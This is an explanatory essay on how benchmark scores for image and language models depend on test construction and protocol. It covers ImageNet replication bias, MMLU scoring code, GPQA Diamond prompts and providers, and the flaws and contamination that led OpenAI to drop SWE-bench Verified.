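Each picture has a *selection frequency*, the fraction of workers who selected it as an example of its category. According to *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020), a picture could enter the original test only if a "convincing majority" of workers selected it. That phrase doesn't specify a fraction. To see how much the selection rule matters, Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new test from the same pool of candidates, each with a different rule.

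| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original pictures | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 for every picture | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

In all three versions, the labels are correct and workers selected the pictures more than 70% of the time on average. But average accuracy differs by about 14 points between the strictest selection rule and the one that matches the originals. That is roughly the full range of scores among post-AlexNet convolutional networks, then the standard design for image recognition. Changing the selection rule, which few readers would ask about, could therefore have determined whether models appeared to match human accuracy.

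A reader who compared scores across versions would also get the models' order wrong. PNASNet scored 72.2% on the matched set and VGG-19 scored 74.2% on the original, so the best model in the study would look worse than one 42 places below it.

### Why the matching failed

The matched set's result in that table is puzzling because its selection frequency was 0.73, close to the 0.71 for the original pictures in the same experiment. If selection frequency determines how hard a picture is, models should have done about as well on both.

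Engstrom and colleagues found much of the answer in how Recht and colleagues had measured the frequencies. Ten or so workers give only a rough estimate of how often workers in general would select a picture. Choosing pictures by such estimates introduces a bias, even when the estimates are right on average.

They explain it with two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and those in the other are fair. Somebody flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that landed heads every time. Out of 10,240 fair coins, about ten would pass. Their record so far matches that of the rigged coins, but on the next ten flips they will land heads about half the time. Nobody could discover this from the first ten flips, because those flips were used to select the coins.

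Something similar happens with the pictures. Most candidates from Flickr had fairly low true selection frequencies because nobody had filtered them, while the ImageNet pictures had already passed a selection. Suppose one picture from each source gets a reading of 75%. Chance probably raised the Flickr picture's reading, so its true frequency is probably below 75%. The ImageNet picture's true frequency is probably higher than the Flickr picture's. Pairing them by their readings therefore puts a harder picture in the new test.

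In a simplified model of the process, the new set is a mixture. A share *n*/(*n* + α + β) of it has the intended spread of selection frequencies, where *n* is the number of workers per picture and α and β describe the pool of candidates. The rest resembles the unfiltered pool. If α and β are both 2, the intended share is 71% with ten workers per picture and 91% with forty, and no finite number of workers brings it to 100%.

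To test the explanation on the real pictures, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each one. The original pictures now averaged 85.2% and the new, matched ones 80.7%, so the new pictures, which had been 2 points ahead, were about 5 points behind.

Both averages were well above the earlier figures, which could raise doubts about whether the two experiments were comparable. Engstrom and colleagues had paid workers more and admitted only those with good records. They argue that this should affect old and new pictures alike, since workers could not tell which was which. They also found signs of the bias in Recht and colleagues' own data. With five workers per picture instead of ten, the fall in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as the explanation predicts. When they chose pictures using five workers' judgements and checked them against the held-back judgements, the figures from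 those five workers were 2 to 3 points too high.

They then estimated how models would have scored on new pictures with the same true selection frequencies as the old ones. Before any adjustment, the average fall in accuracy was 11.7 points. Reweighting the pictures by the new readings reduced it to 5.7, but some bias remained because even 40 workers give an imperfect reading. A standard correction, which estimates the bias by leaving out one worker at a time, reduced the fall to 4.6. Finally, they fitted a statistical model of the true frequencies and of how accuracy depends on them, and got 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. On that estimate, the bias accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points, or about 70%.

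The last two figures rest on assumptions about the shape of the error, but they come from different methods and are fairly similar. The reply also weakens one of the 2019 findings. After correction, a one-point gain on the original test goes with a gain of 1.01 points (±0.09) on the new one, so there is no longer good evidence that better models lose less. There is still no sign of the pattern that heavy tuning would produce.

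Recht and colleagues had attributed the drop in accuracy to slightly harder pictures, and Engstrom and colleagues mostly explain how those pictures got in despite the matching. Part of the remaining 3.6 points may come from drift in what workers counted as a good example. The original pictures had passed the standards of both the first workers and those hired years later, while the new pictures had passed only the later standards. Nobody can test this without knowing more about how the original workers judged.

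### Why the order of the models survived

A fall that affects every model about equally is a protocol effect, so it does little harm to a researcher who only wants to know whether a new design beats an old one. Recht and colleagues offer a simple account of why the order might hold, though they warn against taking it as the true explanation. Give each model a skill *s*, and let the difficulty of the pictures in a test follow a bell curve with average μ and spread σ. Under their assumptions,

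accuracy = Φ((*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the function that turns a position on the standard bell curve into a probability. Take two invented models with skills of 1.0 and 0.5, and a spread of 1. On a test with average difficulty 0 they score 76% and 64%. On a harder test with average difficulty 0.5 they score 64% and 50%. The model with more skill always scores higher, whatever the values of μ and σ.

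The account assumes that a picture is equally difficult for every model. But if one model does poorly on sketches and another on crowded scenes, a new test with more sketches could change their ranking.

*ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) went further in testing whether models keep their ranking on different data. It built a dataset meant to differ from ImageNet as much as possible except in size. Like ImageNet, it has 1,000 categories with 1,000 pictures each, but the two share no categories. Software chose the pictures from a huge web collection by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions, and no person checked the labels.

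Salaudeen and Hardt took nine model designs from AlexNet onwards and trained each from scratch on the new pictures. They tuned the same few settings for every design, with the same tuning budget. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, so in both cases the best design scored about one and a half times as high as AlexNet.

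The result concerns designs, whereas Recht and colleagues had tested finished models on new pictures. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt recreated ImageNet's categories by choosing pictures by their captions, and models trained on ImageNet did much worse on the new pictures. A design can therefore work well on many kinds of pictures even when a particular model trained with it does not.

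Hardt's group has also argued that wrong labels don't necessarily change how models rank. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* recommends collecting only one label per picture when annotators are unreliable. Suppose a fifth of the labels are wrong at random and models almost never match a wrong label by luck. Models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% would then score about 72% and 64%. These scores are far too low, but their order is right. The order could be wrong if the wrong labels resembled one model's mistakes, for example because a related model had written them.

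Hardt is still critical of benchmarks. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026), he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to the article, he thinks they are fundamentally broken but fixable, and he studies why they have driven progress anyway.

### Does this hold for language models?

Even for images, model rankings are not always so stable. Salaudeen and Hardt mention earlier work in which rankings did not carry over cleanly from ImageNet to some smaller and older datasets, although the scores were strongly correlated. *LOVM* (2023) studied models that handle both pictures and text, and found that ranking them by ImageNet accuracy missed changes in order between datasets. Salaudeen and Hardt warn against extending their finding to the use of benchmarks to score what a model can do.

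All nine designs in that experiment learned from the same pictures with equal tuning. Developers of today's language models, by contrast, choose their own training data, and evaluators can't retrain the finished models on neutral material. One model may have seen many problems like those in a test and another very few, and this difference can reverse their ranking when the test changes.

The protocol also has more parts that can favour one model over another. The Decoder reports that changing the scaffold on a coding test moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Unequal shifts like these could reorder models with similar scores, as can a new version of an index that combines several tests.

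People also care most about the order when competitors are close. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes an analysis of Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes between pairs of answers. Researchers at MIT and IBM found that removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed which model came first. The models that swapped places were two versions of GPT-4. The researchers had searched for the most influential votes, so removing two at random would almost certainly not change the leader. On MT-Bench, which uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, they had to remove 92 of 3,355 judgements to change it. Those models are now old, but a narrow lead between newer ones would be vulnerable in the same way.

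On ImageNet, too, PNASNet and NASNet-A were 0.4 points apart on the original test and changed places on the new one, while AlexNet stayed 64th. It seems reasonable to expect that language models with very different scores on a good test will usually keep their order on a similar one, but much less reasonable to expect this of the top three on a leaderboard.

Some decisions also depend on the score itself. If a buyer required 75% accuracy, PNASNet would pass on the original ImageNet pictures and fail on the matched ones. Its rank, which is near the top on both, would not show whether it met the requirement.

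## MMLU and GPQA Diamond: one set of questions, several ways of scoring

Scores can differ widely even when the test is unchanged. In 2023, one model scored 63.7%, 63.6% or 48.8% on the same questions, depending on whose software marked its answers.

MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, is a test of 14,042 questions, each with four options, in 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, US history and law. Almost every evaluator of language models has used it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models, made MMLU one of four tests on its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of such models. Users noticed that LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, scored much lower there than in Meta's own paper. In a discussion thread, *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, one user called this unfair to LLaMA and blamed the way the leaderboard's software handled *tokens*,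 the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.

### One model, three scores

Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three versions of the MMLU evaluation code on eight models. The leaderboard used the lm-evaluation-harness, open software from the non-profit EleutherAI. Meta had adapted code by MMLU's creators at Berkeley. The third version came from HELM, a collection of tests from Stanford. The number in most model names is the model's size in billions of parameters, and the scores are percentages.

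| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

The harness scored Falcon-40B 3.9 points above LLaMA-65B, while the original code scored it 7.8 points below. Compared with the original code, the harness lowered LLaMA-65B's score by about 15 points but raised Falcon-7B's by almost 10, so it was not simply stricter. The original code gave Falcon-7B a score close to the 25% that random guessing would get on four-option questions, so only the harness showed it performing above chance.

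Nobody could publish a single conversion factor for these scores, as the laboratories that redefined the ohm could for resistors, because the same change of software lowered some scores and raised others. Hugging Face gives the example of someone who trains a perfect copy of LLaMA-65B, tests it with the harness and compares the result with Meta's published score. They would probably conclude that they had ruined the training.

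### What counts as the model's answer

A language model doesn't tick a box, so the software has to turn the probabilities of the possible next tokens into an answer. The three programs did this differently:

- The original code compares the probabilities of only four tokens, the letters A, B, C and D. The most probable letter counts as the answer, even if the model would really have written something else.
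- HELM has the model write its answer. To score the point, the correct letter must be the most probable of all the tokens in the model's vocabulary.
- The harness, in its version of January 2023, compared the probabilities of whole answers, each made up of the letter and the text that follows it.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated on the assumption that the model has already written the ones before it:

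P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

Suppose the model is given an invented multiple-choice question about which gas plants absorb for photosynthesis. It gives the word "The" a probability of 0.30, because it tends to answer in full sentences, and gives the four letters the probabilities in the table. All other tokens in its vocabulary share the remaining 0.10.

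| Option | Probability of the letter | Probability of the text after the letter | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Oxygen | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.180 |
| B. Carbon dioxide (correct) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| C. Nitrogen | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| D. Hydrogen | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

The original code marks the model right because B is the most probable of the four letters. HELM marks it wrong because "The" is more probable than B. The harness also marks it wrong. After the letter B, the model might have written "CO2" instead of "Carbon dioxide", which lowers the probability of option B's full text below that of option A.

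Comparing the probabilities of whole answers puts long ones at a disadvantage, since each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Evaluators can correct for this by *normalising*, for instance by dividing the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens. If option A has three tokens and option B has four, A gets ln(0.180)/3 = −0.57 and B gets ln(0.125)/4 = −0.52. B now has the higher score, so the model's answer is marked correct again.

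In the real results, the two programs that scored letters gave every model scores within 2.4 points of each other. All three programs put five solved examples before each question, which show the model that it should answer with a letter, so a word like "The" probably came first only rarely.

The scoring rules cannot explain every difference in the results. If the correct letter is more probable than every other token, it is also more probable than the other three letters, so the original code marks correct every answer that HELM does. With identical prompts, HELM's score could therefore never be higher, yet Falcon-40B scored 57.1% with HELM and 55.8% with the original code. The prompts differed slightly. HELM put "Question:" before each question. The harness did too, but it also added "Choices:" before the options and left out the opening line that names the subject.

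To isolate the effect of the scoring rule, EleutherAI's Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, kept the MMLU prompt fixed and changed only whether the software compared the letters or the texts of the answers. Switching from letters to texts lowered Mistral-7B's score from 58.6% to 48.3% and raised Falcon-7B's from 25.4% to 29.1%. Strong models lost and weak ones gained, as in 2023, so the scoring rule alone can produce this pattern. The sizes of the changes aren't exactly comparable with those from 2023, because this experiment gave no solved examples and compared the texts without their letters.

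Hugging Face did not claim that any one rule was right. Its staff considered the rule with the highest average score, because it would bring out the most ability in the models. But comparing only the probabilities of the four answer letters in effect gives the model a list of allowed replies, which may help weak models too much. Developers of closed models also do not always let outsiders see these probabilities. Volunteers eventually changed the harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face reran the whole leaderboard.

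### What EleutherAI learned from running everyone's tests

MMLU came with code for testing language models. Many other popular tests were older than the practice of prompting a model, so they had no official prompt format. For one of these, a set of school science questions called ARC, OpenAI's researchers used a *cloze* format when they tested GPT-3 in 2020. In this format, the prompt contains the question without the options, and the software compares how probable each answer's text is as a continuation. Others later listed the options and asked for a letter, as in MMLU.

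On the harder part of ARC, Biderman and colleagues found that Mistral-7B scored 50.1% in the cloze format and 72.4% in the letter format, while Llama-2-7B scored 43.5% and 42.8%. Mistral's lead was therefore 6.6 points in the cloze format and 29.6 in the letter format. The researchers also tried to reproduce the published ARC score of Mixtral, a larger Mistral model whose developers had not described their set-up. No cloze version reproduced the score, but the letter format gave a figure consistent with it.

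Each of these ARC scores has a 95% margin of error of less than 3 points. That margin accounts only for chance variation in which questions are in the test, not for the choice of format, and another format could add more than 20 points.

Biderman and colleagues advise evaluators never to copy a rival model's score from another paper unless they can confirm that the same code produced it. They recommend publishing the code, because the prompts printed in papers are often wrong or edited for readability. They also recommend releasing the models' full answers, so that others can score them again under a different rule. Releasing the answers matters most for models that can be withdrawn. When OpenAI withdrew code-davinci-002 in January 2024, hundreds of studies, if not more, became impossible to repeat.

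The harness now reports a version number for each test, and EleutherAI raises it whenever a change affects the scoring, so users can see that the test has been redefined instead of mistaking the change for drift. But EleutherAI deliberately left the choice of protocol to users, so two people who use different settings can both report a score "from the harness" and have measured different things.

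Some developers had reported MMLU scores obtained with unusual prompting. In response, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) gave results from simple, standardised prompts and published every prompt and prediction.

### OLMES: a standard that gives its reasons

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) argued that most developers had not adopted the existing standard prompts because nobody had explained why they were better than the alternatives. Its example was again ARC, on which Meta reported 78.6% for Llama-3-8B and the Open LLM Leaderboard reported 60.2%. Both results were described as "25-shot", meaning with 25 solved examples, but Meta had used letters and the leaderboard had used the cloze format. Llama-3-8B was 11 points ahead of Llama-2-13B in Meta's figures and less than a point ahead on the leaderboard.

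OLMES fixes the whole protocol for ten multiple-choice tests, including MMLU and ARC, and gives a reason for each choice. It uses five solved examples because adding more rarely changes the score much and takes more compute. The examples are hand-picked to exclude faulty ones and to avoid unbalanced answers, such as four out of five being A. Many models treat "A" at the start of a line and "A" after a space as different tokens, so OLMES puts a space before each option's letter to make it the same token as the letter in the answer. For most tests with over 1,500 questions, it uses a random 1,000, on the grounds that prompt wording usually changes the score more than dropping the other questions would.

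The cloze format needs a rule for normalising probabilities, and Gu and colleagues compared four such rules on 15 models. For ARC's harder questions, they divide an answer's probability by the probability the model gives it without the question. Otherwise an unusual phrase such as "whirlpool bath" would score lower than "bathtub" because people write it less often. They use no normalisation on a test with only yes or no answers. Dividing by the number of letters gave some models slightly better scores there, but only because "yes" is one letter longer than "no".

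The choice between cloze and letters mattered far more than any of these four rules. Llama-3-70B scored 69.0% on ARC's harder questions in the cloze format and 93.7% with letters, while the eight weakest models scored close to chance with letters and did better in the cloze format. Gu and colleagues also followed a model called OLMo through its training. On MMLU with letters, it scored at chance until it had been trained on about 400 billion tokens, although its cloze score showed that it had already learned some of the material. They concluded that answering with a letter is a separate skill, which a model can lack even when it has learned the subject.

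OLMES therefore tests every model in both formats and keeps the better score. The measurand is then the knowledge a model can show in whichever format suits it better. Two OLMES scores in one column can come from different formats, though the published results mark the format used for each. Someone choosing a model for an application that needs replies in a fixed format might prefer the letter score alone.

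The 2024 standard covered only multiple-choice questions, and only *base models*, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Gu and colleagues postponed written reasoning and the problem of finding the answer in it.

### The leaderboard's revision and closure

Hugging Face had dealt with drift by *pinning* the harness, which means running every model on one fixed version. This kept the leaderboard's scores comparable with one another, but EleutherAI kept improving the software, and people who installed a newer version got scores that differed from the leaderboard's. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, the company had tested more than 7,500 models by the time it launched a second version of the leaderboard in 2024.

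The old tests had become too easy, and some developers had apparently trained models on the questions or very similar ones. The marking was also faulty. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the software stopped reading a model's reply at the first colon. Some models that wrote long explanations scored zero but later did well on a harder mathematics test. Hugging Face replaced all the tests with six harder ones and worked with EleutherAI to check each implementation by hand.

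It also changed the way it combined scores. The new leaderboard put random guessing at 0 and a perfect score at 100:

normalised score = 100 × (raw score − chance) / (100 − chance)

In Hugging Face's example, model A scores 0 on a test with written answers and 52 on a two-option test, while model B scores 10 and 40. A leads on the raw averages, 26 to 25. But guessing gets 50 on a two-option test, so normalisation counts 50 or less as 0 and rescales the scores above it to run up to 100. A's 52 becomes 4 and B's 40 becomes 0, which puts B ahead on the averages, 5 to 2. Normalisation and the new tests together rearranged the leaderboard, and *Challenging Human-Level Models* reports that some models moved by as many as 59 places.

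Correcting a scoring fault caused a larger change. In February 2025 Hugging Face found that its software had rejected correct answers to MATH-Hard, a set of competition problems, because of their formatting. It rescored 3,751 submissions. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports an average gain of 4.66 points on that test, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. Because one central leaderboard held all the results, the fault affected thousands of scores, but Hugging Face could correct them all at once.

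The leaderboard closed the next month. In a post on Hugging Face's site, burtenshaw called it "completed, retired, dead", listed specialised leaderboards that others maintained, and argued that sharing the work was more sustainable than relying on a single company. A user replied that these leaderboards mostly covered the big providers' models, and that independent developers now had nowhere to compare their own. The user had a point. Several leaderboards can share the cost of testing, but their scores cannot replace a common ranking unless they also use the same protocol.

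### Six points on GPQA Diamond

Evaluators now often have models write out their reasoning and then extract the final letter instead of comparing probabilities, but they still have to choose a prompt. Epoch AI looked at four popular programs for running GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions with four options each. EleutherAI's harness prompts the model to think step by step and by default sets the sampling temperature to 0 for models it reaches over the internet. OpenAI's general test software also prompts for reasoning, but it specifies the wording of the last line and uses a temperature of 0.5. The code that OpenAI published with its open model gpt-oss prompts only for the final letter and uses a temperature of 1.0. A program from the chip company Groq copies most of OpenAI's general prompt but leaves out the instruction to reason.

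Epoch AI ran gpt-oss with various prompts and temperatures, and its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Six points would be a noticeable gap on a leaderboard, but on this test it is only 12 questions. If *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* the number of questions, the standard error of a single run is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198) ≈ 0.030

or 3.0 percentage points. A difference between two independent runs contains the error of both, so its standard error is √2 times as large, about 4.2 points. Statisticians usually call a difference significant when it exceeds about two standard errors, here 8.3 points, and 6 falls short of that. Detecting a gap of 6 points in this way would take about 380 questions, and a gap of 2 points about 3,400.

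The calculation somewhat overstates the error, because it treats each run as if it used a different set of 198 questions. The runs shared the same questions, so part of the error cancels. However, 74% and 80% are the lowest and highest results from several settings, and extremes are further apart than two typical runs even when the settings make no difference. Repeating a run is a more direct check, and Epoch AI saw variation in this range even with a single implementation.

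By the same formula, the standard error of LLaMA-65B's score on MMLU's 14,042 questions is about 0.4 points. In the 2023 dispute, the original code and the harness gave scores 14.8 points apart, a gap too large to be explained by noise.

Epoch AI concludes that prompts now have a small effect on scores on simple tests like GPQA Diamond, at least for models trained to reason before answering. They can still have a large effect in tests of agents, where the prompt is part of the scaffold.

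### The company that serves the model

Several companies may serve the same open model under the same name. Epoch AI tested several such models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, keeping everything else constant and averaging four runs for each. Every model's score differed between providers, but the size of the difference varied by model.

Many of the faults involved the length of replies. Models that reason before answering may write tens of thousands of tokens, and the provider sets a limit. Some providers enforced a lower limit than they advertised, and others returned empty or unfinished replies before reaching any limit. A model that runs out of tokens before giving its final letter scores zero for the question, even if its reasoning was correct. The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens for this test, so Epoch AI had to exclude providers with lower limits. In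 rare cases the model repeated part of its reply until it reached the limit.

Another fault affected the reasoning effort setting of gpt-oss, which users can set to low, medium or high. When Epoch AI sent requests to Amazon's service through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many providers, the setting was lost on the way, and all three levels performed the same. Someone who saw only those results would conclude that extra reasoning does not help the model.

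Some providers also refused requests because too many had arrived at once. Epoch AI retried each question up to three times and then counted it as wrong. This makes sense for judging providers, but it exaggerates how much the choice of provider would affect a careful evaluation. For its own published scores, Epoch AI normally repeats a run until no errors remain. That would remove the refusals, but not a reply that was cut short and looks complete to the software. (OpenRouter paid for the requests on its platform, and Epoch AI says it kept full editorial control.)

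The format in which software sends requests to a model can also affect its score. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports that its model scored 23 points higher on tau-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer, when tested through MiniMax's own interface than through the common format that OpenAI introduced. This is a developer's claim about its own product, but an evaluator who uses the common format for every model to treat them all alike could put some at a disadvantage.

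The developer's own service is the obvious reference, but evaluators may not want to send secret questions there, because developers often protect data less well than other providers do. They then try other providers until one reproduces a known score. For a new model, the only known score may be the one its developer published. Using that score to pick a provider is a good check for faults, but it makes the evaluation a less independent test of the developer's claim.

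## SWE-bench Verified: how a shared coding test lost its standing

SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair software. It is much harder to mark than GPQA Diamond, where the right answer is a single letter, because a repair can take many correct forms. In August 2024 OpenAI and the test's creators published an improved version, SWE-bench Verified, and its scores became a standard part of model announcements. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting the score and advised other developers to do the same.

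### From a bug report to a test item

The original SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, has 2,294 items from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Users report faults in these projects in posts called *issues*. A programmer then proposes a repair, usually with new tests, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main code.

Each SWE-bench item is built from a resolved issue in a software project. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's *repository*, which is all of its code, as it stood before the repair. It has to write a *patch*, a set of changes to that code. The harness then runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. The first group failed before the human repair and passed after it, so these tests check that the fault is gone. The second group passed both before and after, so these check that the patch has broken nothing else. The model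 gets the point only if every test passes.

The programmers wrote these tests to check one particular repair, not every repair that would work. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user complained that the software ignored a setting called "copy". The hidden test requires the repaired code to issue a warning in the exact words the programmers agreed on in a discussion the model can't read.

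### How reviewers chose the 500 items

OpenAI worked with 93 software developers, who first had to pass a trial based on 50 items that its own engineers had labelled. Three developers reviewed each of 1,699 items taken at random from the original test. Each developer separately rated, from 0 to 3, how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded an item if any of the three gave it a 2 or a 3 on either scale or reported another major fault.

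Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the items for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. Many items had both faults, and OpenAI removed 68.3% of the items in total. About 540 remained. OpenAI made the final set of 500 by keeping as many as it could of the items that would take a developer over an hour and picking the rest at random.

With a scaffold called Agentless, GPT-4o scored 16% on the original test and 33.2% on Verified. The model had not improved, so changing the test alone had doubled its score. Part of the rise came from easier items. More than a fifth of the original items would take a developer over an hour, compared with fewer than a tenth of Verified's. But scores also rose among items of similar difficulty, which suggests that the reviewers had removed impossible items as well as hard ones.

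The filter also removed some solvable items. If GPT-4o could solve 33.2% of the surviving items, and 31.7% of items survived, then the survivors account for 10.5 of its original 16 points. The other 5.5 points must have come from the discarded items, so it solved about 8% of them. This estimate is rough because the final 500 items were not a random sample of the survivors. OpenAI acknowledged that the filter had probably removed too many items. It also warned, on the day it released the test, that models trained on text from the internet had probably seen the material.

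### One name, many ways of running it

The new name at least told readers that the items had changed. Nothing in the name told them which scaffold a developer had used. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for Epoch AI, compared scores for the same models under different scaffolds:

| Model | Lower score | Higher score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
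| GPT-4o | 23% (SWE-Agent) | 33.2% (Agentless) | 10.2 points |
| Claude 3.7 | 62.3% | 70.2% (custom scaffold) | 7.9 points |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 33% (Epoch AI's tools) | 57.6% (Agentless, reported by DeepSeek) | 24.6 points |

Comparing DeepSeek's model under Epoch AI's tools with GPT-4o under Agentless would suggest that the two are equally good, but their scores are 24 points apart when both use Agentless. Brand and Denain noticed that some models often failed to call the tools in Epoch AI's scaffold, and so failed the task whether or not they could have fixed the bug. Developers also tune their models for some scaffolds more than others.

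The problem persists with newer models. Epoch AI reported score differences on this test of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking. Both figures are larger than the total rise in the best published score, from 74.9% to 80.9%, over the six months before OpenAI's withdrawal.

Some scaffolds have the model write several patches and then submit the most promising one. If a model solves an item half the time, five independent attempts have a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of including at least one success. A scaffold that always picked a correct patch when there was one would therefore score 97% on such items instead of 50%. Real scaffolds do worse than this because they have no access to the hidden tests, but they still raise the score somewhat, at a higher cost. Brand and Denain prefer the score from a single attempt, which is closer to what someone using a coding tool experiences.

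Developers did not all run the same items either. OpenAI tested o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 because it could not get the other 23 to run reliably on its systems. Anthropic used 489 for one model and all 500 for later ones. Epoch AI uses 484 for its own results, which it publishes on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

A model that solves 358 of 477 items, with 23 left out of the full 500, scores 75.1%. Its score on the full set would be 71.6% if it failed all 23 missing items and 76.2% if it solved them all. The real effect is probably much smaller. Epoch AI calculated that dropping the 16 items it leaves out would move GPT-5 Mini from 59.9% to 59.8% on a public leaderboard. The missing items matter far less than the scaffold, even though they look alarming in a footnote that may not mention the scaffold.

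A less obvious choice is how much of the project's history to leave in the repository. A repository can store old and new versions of the code together, so a model might find the human fix in a later version. Epoch AI deletes everything later than the issue and cuts off network access.

### A small scaffold for everyone

As a remedy, the SWE-bench team released a deliberately simple scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, in July 2025. The model works through a command line, without the special editing and search tools of other scaffolds. SWE-bench's website advertises a score of 65% on Verified "in 100 lines of Python". Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, put the scaffold at about 9,000 lines, presumably counting the supporting code. He welcomed the team's "Bash Only" leaderboard, which runs every model in this scaffold, because its scores do not come from the companies that sell the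 models.

A common scaffold can still favour some models over others. A model whose developer trained it to use a particular editing tool may lose more from working without that tool than a rival does. The scores also say less about what people can get from a model in practice, since they mostly use it in products such as Claude Code or Codex. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold usually enough for comparing models, and recommends the leading products for finding out how much the best models can do. (A similar disagreement led ARC Prize to publish two official scores for one model.)

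Epoch AI also changed its own scaffold, but it announced the change. In February 2026 it upgraded the tools, the environments and the limits on text, and scores rose significantly. It labeled the new procedure version 2.0.0, retested key models, and left the older results out of its default graph.

### The audit of February 2026

By then progress on Verified had slowed, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the cause was the models or the test items. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines 138 items that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each item, and another team checked every fault they reported.

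They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 items, or about 82. In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. For instance, one set of tests tries to load a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails immediately. In another 26, the tests checked for things outside the issue. For example, one human repair resolved three issues in a mathematics library at once, but the item describes only one of them and tests for all three. The remaining 7 had various other faults.

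The 59.4% applies only to the audited items, which were ones that models often failed. Tests that reject correct solutions are unusually common among such items because they make models fail. If 59.4% of all 500 items were impossible, no model could score above 40.6%, but several had already passed 80%. The 82 known cases are 16.4% of the 500. If the reviewers were right, that is a minimum, because they did not examine the other 362 items.

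It is still well above the 5–10% that Brand and Denain estimated in 2025, also from hard items. They found 85 items that none of the top five entries on the leaderboard solved, inspected 40 of them and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all the unsolved items gave about 6%, and extending it to items that only one or two entries had solved gave 10%. OpenAI looked at more items and used more reviewers for each. All 82 items had satisfied all three reviewers in 2024, so people can evidently disagree about whether the same issue and tests are fair.

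The hidden tests can also be too lenient, which an audit of failures is unlikely to reveal. METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI agents, asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review patches that had passed. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that they would have rejected about half. Their projects account for only 95 of the 500 items, and maintainers can object to things that no user would notice. Even so, Verified's scores overstate how often a model produces work that a project would accept, although they understate how often it can fix the reported fault, because some tests reject correct fixes.

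### Had the models seen the answers?

OpenAI's other reason for abandoning the test was that models had been exposed to its items in training. It had GPT-5 question three models about every item for up to 15 turns to try to draw out what they had memorized. Each model could reproduce the human-written fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some items. Gemini 3 Flash, given only an item's ID number, reproduced details of the problem and the fix, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5 had access to the correct fix during the questioning and might have revealed parts of it, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for such leaks.

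These examples prove exposure but do not show how much it raised the scores. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured both. To measure exposure, human experts revealed an issue to a model bit by bit, without its code, and noted when the model supplied details they had not yet given. Every model tested showed clear signs of exposure on more than 65% of Verified's items and recalled part of the actual repair or its tests on more than 18%.

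To measure the effect on scores, the researchers disguised the repositories without changing what the code does. They reworded the issue, renamed files and functions, reordered the functions in each file, and rewrote code near the fault. For example, a class called "QuerySet" could become "LedgerSuite", with "Ledger" replacing "Query" everywhere else. After reordering or rewriting code, they ran the project's tests to confirm that the fault remained and everything else still worked.

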